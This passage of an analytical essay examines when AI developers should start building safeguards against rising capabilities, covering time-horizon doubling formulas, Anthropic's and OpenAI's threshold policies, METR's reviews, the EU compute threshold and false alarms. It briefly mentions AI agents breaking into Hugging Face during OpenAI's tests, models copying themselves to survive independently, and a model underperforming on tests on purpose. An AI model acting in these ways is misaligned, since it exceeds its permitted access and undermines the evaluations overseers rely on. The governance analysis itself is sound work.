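*H*(start) = *H*₁ × 2^(−*L*/*d*)

With a doubling time of 110 days, there are 2.73 doublings in 300 days, which is a factor of 6.6. Dividing 160 hours by 6.6 gives 24 hours. The table also includes METR's fastest estimate from January and a doubling time close to the seven months in its original study.

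| Doubling time | Days until 160 hours | Horizon at which to start | Time left before starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 295 | 15 hours | None (5 days late) |
| 110 days | 365 | 24 hours | 65 days |
| 207 days | 690 | 59 hours | 390 days |

On the fastest trend, the team should have begun last week, while on the slowest it could wait another year. Today's horizon doesn't appear in the second formula, so the team can fix its trigger before a disappointing test result gives anyone a reason to move it. The lead time is in the exponent, so changing it has a large effect on the trigger. If the team could build the safeguard in 190 days instead of 300, the trigger on the middle trend would double to 48 hours.

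A lead time of 300 days is realistic. On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for finding them through its bug bounty programme. It allowed 316 days, until 1 January 2027, and was only moderately confident of succeeding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished early, on 6 October, after 229 days. Time horizons that double every 110 days would have grown about fourfold in that period.

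The choice of sign can matter more than the lead time. If the attacker can keep trying and needs only a 10% success rate, then on the simple curve with *k* = 1, a model reaches that rate on 160-hour tasks once its 50% horizon is 18 hours, which the best model in the example has almost reached.

### Allowing for bad measurements

So far the team has assumed that it knows the best model's horizon exactly and learns of any change at once. Suppose instead that it tests every *G* days, and that the true horizon could be *m* times the measured one. A model might pass the trigger the day after a test, so the cautious formula adds the whole gap to the lead time and divides by the error:

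*H*(start) = *H*₁ × 2^(−(*L* + *G*)/*d*) / *m*

The next table assumes tests every 90 days and a possible error of a factor of two, slightly less than the upward error METR allowed for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Doubling time | Lead time only | With 90 days between tests | With twofold error as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 15 hours | 7.7 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 110 days | 24 hours | 14 hours | 6.9 hours |
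| 207 days | 59 hours | 43 hours | 22 hours |

With the best model at 16 hours, a cautious team should have started about six months ago under the fastest trend and four and a half months ago under the middle one. Under the slowest, it still has three months. Better measurement would help a great deal, because a twofold error shifts the start date by one doubling time.

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin meant to keep a model that passed its tests well short of the dangerous level. According to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted in 2024 that its evaluations in one area had not established this buffer and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed testing.

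A sixfold margin probably wouldn't have been enough anyway. If compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times more efficient each year, their product grows sixfold in about eight months. That is less than the 300 days the team in the example needs, even with no allowance for error.

### OpenAI's two cyber levels

OpenAI grades hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework. In the version it published in 2025, a model rated High needed safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needed them during development as well. OpenAI first treated a launch as High in cyber capability on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex under that rating as a precaution. On 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model.

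Those dates are 208 days apart. If OpenAI had waited for the High rating to start work on a safeguard for Critical models that takes 300 days to build, the safeguard would have arrived three months late. Reaching one level gives useful warning of the next only if models take longer to get there than the developer takes to prepare, and faster progress shortens the time between levels.

OpenAI did have some shorter-term warning. In early August it said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. It then gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. Restricting access is quick, so it is a sensible stopgap until a permanent safeguard is ready, but it does little to prevent accidents inside the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's own tests,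 seven weeks before OpenAI rated any model Critical.

### Anthropic's doubling marker

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns how fast AI improves. The February version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, set the threshold at a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI was improving twice as fast or that researchers were getting twice as much done. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the first.

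Tracking the pace matters because a faster pace shortens the warning for everything else. If horizons started doubling every 55 days instead of 110, the security team's simple trigger would fall from 24 hours to under four.

Anthropic has since revised the definition. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a doubling now means making the progress expected from "two years at baseline" in one year. The baseline is the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, and also the fastest rate it has seen over an extended period without them. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and progress must seem likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects such a doubling, or if a single model could replace all its researchers and engineers at competitive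 cost. It doesn't think such a model is close.

### The dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed it

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its findings. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because of its small sample. It also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

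In August, Anthropic said that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

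According to Zvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document it published with that model in September. Anthropic still held that it had not sustained a doubling. In November, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that on her own reading of its report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold looked as if it "has already been crossed".

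Anthropic partly agreed within days. In its prospectus of 26 October, it had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, in an amendment that Zinner quotes, it said "we have met this threshold based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, but not on what it had observed from current models. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

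Both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The remaining disagreement is about when Anthropic crossed the threshold and on what evidence. No measurement could have settled whether it had done so by July. Even METR's later estimate for November, read loosely as a probability distribution, leaves roughly a 40% chance that the true figure was above two. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to base a decision on.

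The wording of the threshold matters more. If METR's guess about AI's share of the speed-up is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.7 times the old rate. In that case, Anthropic hadn't reached the threshold if AI must account for the entire doubling, but one could reasonably say that it had, or was about to, if AI need only supply a substantial part.

Anthropic also had a good reason to rely on expectations, since a change of pace shows up slowly in benchmark scores. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year, and individual models typically score 3 points above or below the trend. If the pace doubles, the index will be less than 4 points above the old trend after three months, a gap that one good model could explain. After six months the gap will be 7.5 points, which is much harder to dismiss. A company that waited to see the doubling in the scores would lose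 about half a year of preparation.

Outsiders can't check a company's forecasts if it keeps them private. Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment, and Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the models Anthropic has in mind or the acceleration it expects from them. A company that can use private forecasts to declare a threshold met could as easily use them to declare it unmet. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, promised in the statement printed by ETV Bharat that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

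### What happens after a crossing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable, so reaching a threshold could stop development. The February 2026 rewrite made any promised delay depend on competitors.

Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. It would then wait until its own protections matched theirs. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge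 as competition heats up* says that in practice, Anthropic would not stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better.

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The argument is serious, but the two situations may hardly ever arise, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and a company seldom has strong evidence about its rivals' unreleased models. For most threshold crossings, the policy therefore requires other work. At the doubling threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, central logs of all critical AI development that AI will search for problems, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports with outside review. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry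 but says it cannot commit to them alone.

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and kept a stronger internal model unreleased, but did not slow development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The April revision also stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had done so, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. He said in his essay, summarised in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. General releases of new frontier models are also on hold. A six-week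 delay is long in a close race but is only about a seventh of the 300 days in the example.

Amodei also described a rule that doesn't depend on a forecast. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it now bars that model from work on future models for 14 days, except for safety research. He wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. The wait starts when a new model arrives, which is easy to recognize, so nobody has to decide whether an acceleration is 1.97 or 2. A fixed wait may still be too short for important tests, which is presumably why he would let an agency extend it.

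### Compute as a legal trigger

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ operations as part of its definition of a frontier model.

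Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would cross the European threshold in about 29 days. The main advantage of compute as a trigger is that a developer can calculate this before training begins, while every capability test has to wait for at least a partly trained model. Compute is also hard to dispute, and a company can't lower its total by having the model do badly on a test on purpose.

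Training compute is a poor measure of danger. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train would take about 4 × 10²³ three years later, well below the threshold, which stays fixed unless the Commission changes it. Frontier models now exceed the threshold by so much that it can't be used to tell an alarming new model from an ordinary one.

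Recent progress has widened this gap. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in October 2025 that reasoning models had improved largely without larger training runs, with important implications for governance. When a model improves by thinking longer on each question, its training compute doesn't increase. The European rule is best thought of as an inexpensive way to decide which developers have to test their models, and it can't replace the tests.

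Bengio and colleagues, who lead the annual *International AI Safety Report*, needed to publish an update before their next edition. At November's doubling time of 110 days, time horizons grow tenfold in a year, so the best model could be at 16 hours in one edition and at the 160-hour threshold in the next, with no warning in between.

### False alarms and late ones

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI changes faster than evidence about its risks arrives, so acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. A threshold lets a team decide in advance which of these risks it would rather take, although it doesn't remove the dilemma.

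The newsvendor calculation applies here too. Suppose each day a safeguard is ready before it is needed costs $1 million, and each day of exposure without it costs $9 million. The team should then aim for a finish date with a 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, chance that the threshold is crossed first. Suppose also that the security team gives the 110-day trend a 50% chance and each of the other two 25%.

Starting today then costs about $139 million on average, mostly because the safeguard is ready too soon. Waiting 65 days, so that the safeguard is ready on the middle trend's date, costs about $237 million. Waiting would be better if a day of exposure cost no more than a day of idle readiness. So two people who agree on the forecast can disagree about when to act because they assign different costs to being late, and further study of the trend won't resolve that disagreement. The calculation also assumes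 that exposure causes a steady daily loss, and the risk of an irreversible catastrophe would justify starting earlier.

False alarms have happened. Under its first policy, Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as a reason for stronger safeguards. In 2024, the company decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify them, and made that level a checkpoint for further testing instead. It is less clear whether the stronger protections introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 were a false alarm. Anthropic added them because it could not rule out that the model could help with weapons. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which included that model, found no significant benefit to novices, but it cannot show whether the precaution was needed.

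Frequent testing produces false alarms by chance alone. If a quarterly test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance of at least one in three years is 46%. Requiring two alarms in a row cuts that to about 3% if the errors are independent, but they probably aren't, since a badly designed test will go wrong in the same way each time. Waiting for a second alarm also delays the response by 90 days, during which a model's horizon grows by about three-quarters at the middle rate.

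False alarms may also lead a company's staff to ignore later warnings, which is a reason to be careful about what actions the earliest trigger requires. Logging what agents do is cheap and remains useful even if the danger turns out to be years away. Delaying the training of a flagship model for months is expensive, so a company can reasonably require better evidence for a delay than for logging.
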